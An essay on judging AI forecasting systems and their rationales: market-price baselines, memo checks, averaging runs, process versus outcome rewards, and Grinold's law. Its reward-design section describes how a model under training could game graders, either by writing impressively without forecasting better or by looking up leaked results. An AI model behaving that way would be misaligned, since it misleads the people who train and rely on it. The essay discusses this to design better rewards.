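If a memo predicts that a peace agreement will last until 2032, nobody can score it in time to be useful. A market price can serve as a temporary substitute for the outcome. *AIA Forecaster* reports that on 1,750 open markets, the average squared difference between its system's forecasts and the prices was 0.052 with web search and 0.091 without it. This is reasonable evidence that search helped, because a good forecaster should rarely be far from a good price. But this measure can't show that the system forecasts better than the market, since a system that copied the price would get the best possible score, zero.

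A better test is whether the price later moves toward the system's forecast. If the market price implies 40% and the system forecasts 70%, a rise to 46% over the next month suggests that the forecast reflected something the price did not yet include. Tao and colleagues' trading simulation worked similarly, buying whichever side a model's forecast favored and selling at the next forecast, usually two days later. All four models lost money, between 11 and 14 cents per dollar. Trading costs explain part of this, but prices also tended to move away from the models' forecasts. But on contracts that run for years, prices may hardly move for months, and the market itself may be wrong.

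The evaluator can also ask the system about earlier events that bear on the final one, such as whether both armies will have withdrawn by June. She can find such events in a good memo, which lists what has to happen along the way. She can also check the system's forecasts for contradictions without waiting for outcomes, though passing these checks is weak evidence of accuracy. Until some results arrive, she can use the w from the most similar short-range questions and reduce it, since skill at forecasting months ahead may not extend to years.

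### Checking a single memo

The evaluator can use an estimate of w to decide how much to trust the system's forecasts on average, but she can also check the memo in front of her. Before opening it, she should write down her own forecast, which she will need for the last check.

An evaluator should check the sources and arithmetic first, because these checks are quick and a serious error makes further checks unnecessary. She should take particular care with dates. When Claude Sonnet 5 forecast an American football game between the Eagles and the Titans, it mistook undated pages about a 2018 result for news of the upcoming game. In Tao and colleagues' collection, 63% of the documents had no publication date, and 7% of the dates given were later than the day the document was retrieved.

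Another question was whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a week. The canal's limits allowed at most 226, so anyone who compared the two numbers could see that every slot would have to be filled. All four models read about the limits, but three of them gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market gave 6%.

A memo that passes these checks still has to add information that the baseline lacks. Cao and colleagues have their system check each news item against its starting probability, and the evaluator can likewise check the ceasefire memo's claims against the price. If a newspaper reported talks three weeks ago and traders have been active since, the price almost certainly reflects that report. A local report from this morning may be new to traders.

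She should also consider whether the market price might reflect information missing from the memo. Tao and colleagues used a language model to diagnose forecasts that trailed the market badly. It attributed nearly three times as much of the shortfall to public information that the forecasting models had missed as to information they had misread. For one music album, every search service returned projections of at most 46,000 units sold in the first week. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. A memo based on those projections could have been accurate in every detail and still reached a forecast that was far off. When a memo's forecast differs this much from a busy market's, missing information is often the best explanation.

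Sometimes the models respond to new information better than the market does. One question was whether a new release's average review score would exceed 90. Scores above 90 appeared online the day after release. The models' forecasts rose sharply while the market stayed below 50%, and the answer was yes. A reader could verify those scores in a minute, and they justified a much larger move than a typical w would allow.

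Next, she can commission an equally careful memo arguing that there will be no ceasefire by the end of March. This applies the advice to consider the opposite, except that someone else builds the case. She then has both memos rated by people who don't know which side the system took. If the ratings are about equal, the quality of the original memo gives her no reason to depart from the usual w. If the original is clearly better, the difference may be informative, or the system may just write better for the side its forecast already favors.

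An evaluator can test whether her ratings of memos predict outcomes by counting, over many resolved questions, how often the higher-rated memo argued for what happened. If the true figure is 55%, she will need about 620 questions to distinguish it from a coin flip.

Repeating the run is easier. Suppose five runs of the system give 70%, 45%, 62%, 38% and 55%. The memo she received explains only the highest. The average is 54%, and with a w of 0.2 she would arrive at about 43% rather than 46%. In *AIA Forecaster*, a single forecast scored 0.118 on average and the mean of ten scored 0.114. Most of the improvement came from the first five.

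When runs disagree, it is more useful to look up the facts they disagree about than to choose between their arguments. *AIA Forecaster* tested a language model that looked at ten forecasts and chose the best. It scored 0.119 (lower is better), which was worse than averaging the ten. Another version identified the points of disagreement, searched the web to settle them, and replaced the average only when it was highly confident. It scored 0.1125, slightly better than the average.

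Finally, the evaluator returns to the forecast she wrote down at the start. Suppose it was 43%, the formula gives 46%, and after reading the memo she feels that 60% is about right. If she found no new fact that explains the gap between 46% and 60%, the writing has probably persuaded her more than it should have. Over many questions, she can also compare her forecasts from before and after reading to see whether memos make her more accurate.

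### What to reward

An organization also has to decide whether to reward forecasters for good reasoning or for accurate forecasts. The Good Judgment Project tested this in the last year of its tournament by randomly assigning 1,850 forecasters to one of three scoring systems. They forecast on up to 137 questions over about ten months. Under outcome accountability, only accuracy counted. Under process accountability, half of the score came from activities that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of the person's rationales. A hybrid system gave equal weight to accuracy and process. All three groups had the same training.

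| | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 to 2) | Readings of a rationale that led to a revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The process group, whose members were rewarded for their reasoning, wrote the most persuasive rationales but produced the least accurate group forecasts. The outcome group's lead over it grew during the year, perhaps because outcome-group members were freer to abandon advice that wasn't working. The evidence on individual forecasters is mixed. The difference between the two groups was barely significant for individuals, and the 2022 study of the tournament's rationales, which measured accuracy differently, found a small benefit from process accountability.

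The extra persuasion did no harm in this case. When readers revised their forecasts after seeing a rationale, the new forecasts were more accurate 85% of the time. The improvement was about the same whichever group the writer belonged to. Some of it may have come from readers having more recent news when they revisited their forecasts.

Other studies suggest that the best system depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved judgment on simple tasks but not on more complex ones, where clues must be interpreted together. Political forecasting looks more like the complex tasks. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, found that accountability generally did not improve performance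 on tasks involving a lot of chance, and sometimes made it worse.

Rewarding reasoning that looks good is riskier with AI systems, because reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever was rewarded. If a grader rewards memos that seem careful, the model can increase its reward by forecasting better or by writing more impressively, and the latter is much easier where forecasts barely beat chance.

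The tournament ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with length and 0.07 with accuracy. If the same correlations hold when a developer selects rationales rated one standard deviation above average, those rationales will be about 0.62 standard deviations above average in length and 0.07 in accuracy. Repeated selection could make this imbalance worse, because a model under training can learn to exploit weaknesses in the grader that no human writer was trying to exploit.

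Rewarding outcomes avoids this problem but is noisy. Suppose a model learns to forecast 46% where the market forecasts 40%, and the true probability is 46%. Its Brier score is better than the market's by 0.068 when the event happens and worse by 0.052 when it doesn't. On average it gains 0.0036, while the standard deviation on a single question is 0.06, about 17 times as large. Training therefore needs a great many questions to avoid rewarding luck.

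Several groups have nevertheless trained forecasting models with rewards based on outcomes. Cao and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which Turtel and colleagues did this, and in which Chandak and colleagues did it on a large scale with questions generated from news articles. Generating questions makes up for the shortage of outcomes, but many questions from the same week's news will depend on the same events. If a model can search for past events during training, it may also find leaked results like those in Tao and colleagues' test, and the reward would then teach it to look up answers instead of forecasting.

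A reasonable compromise is to reward the forecast for accuracy and the memo only for things a checker can verify. These include whether the sources exist and support the claims, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the memo identifies what is missing from the price. The reward should not include a general grade for persuasiveness.

### The cost of discounting too much

A small w can look like a reason to ignore AI forecasts altogether, but small edges are valuable when there are many chances to use them. Richard Grinold, a researcher in finance, expressed this in a formula in 1989. Kahn (2018), in *The Future of Investment Management*, explains it in terms of two quantities. The information coefficient is the correlation between an investor's forecasts and the results. The information ratio is the average return above a benchmark divided by the risk taken to earn it. Grinold's approximation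 is:

information ratio = information coefficient × √(independent bets per year)

An information coefficient of 0.05 means predicting the direction correctly only 51.6% of the time. With 400 independent bets a year, it gives an information ratio of 0.05 × √400 = 1. Before expenses, a ratio of 1 typically places an investor in the top tenth of fund managers, with an 84% chance of beating the benchmark in any year.

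Kahn's casino example shows why the number of bets matters so much. When players bet on even numbers in American roulette, the casino wins 52.6% of the time. If they bet $2.5 million on a single spin, the casino's expected winnings are about $130,000, but it has a 47.4% chance of losing $2.5 million. If they spread the same money over 100,000 spins of $25, the casino's expected winnings stay the same, and the standard deviation falls from about $2.5 million to about $8,000.

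Kahn also uses the information coefficient to discount individual recommendations:

expected extra return = information coefficient × volatility × strength of the recommendation

If a stock's return relative to the market has a volatility of 20%, a "very, very positive" tip two standard deviations above average justifies expecting the stock to beat the market by 0.05 × 20% × 2 = 2% when the tipster is good, and by nothing when the tipster has no skill. This is the same idea as w. An investor who applies it to hundreds of tips can discount each one heavily and still profit from them overall.

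The formula generously assumes that bets are independent and skill is steady. If 400 shares all depend on interest rates, they amount to far fewer than 400 independent bets. To account for varying skill, *Active Risk and Information Ratio* argues that dividing the average information coefficient by its standard deviation over time gives a more reliable estimate of the information ratio. With 400 independent bets a year, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.05. If the investor's true skill varies by another 0.05 from year to year, the information ratio falls from 1 to about 0.7. Trading costs reduce it further and can easily eliminate a small edge.

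A foreign ministry may face only four decisions a year like the one about the ceasefire. With the same coefficient of 0.05, its ratio would be 0.1, and it would have about a 54% chance of coming out ahead in a year. It would hardly notice the benefit of using w correctly. An organization that makes thousands of forecasts has much more to lose by setting w to zero. On the heavily traded markets in *AIA Forecaster*, it would have given up the improvement from 0.111 to 0.106.

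Rationales also help people find errors that a bare number would hide, whatever the value of w. Before Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, decided on interest rates in September 2026, all four models in Tao and colleagues' test lowered their forecasts of a rise, while the market's forecast went up. The models' notes kept emphasizing softer inflation, but the bank raised rates. Someone who read the notes could have questioned that emphasis before the decision.

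Rationales also help people combine what they know. If one analyst's 70% forecast is based on a prisoner release and another's 30% on troop movements, a colleague who sees only the numbers can do little more than average them. If she also has the reasons, she can check both reports and take each into account.

Someone who has to act on the forecast also needs the reasons for it. An official who knows only that the chance of a ceasefire is 46% can't tell what to prepare for. If the memo says that a deal depends on both sides accepting foreign monitors by mid-March, the official can offer to supply the monitors, or watch for a refusal and change plans early. The memo can be worth reading for this alone, even if it changes the forecast by only a few percentage points.
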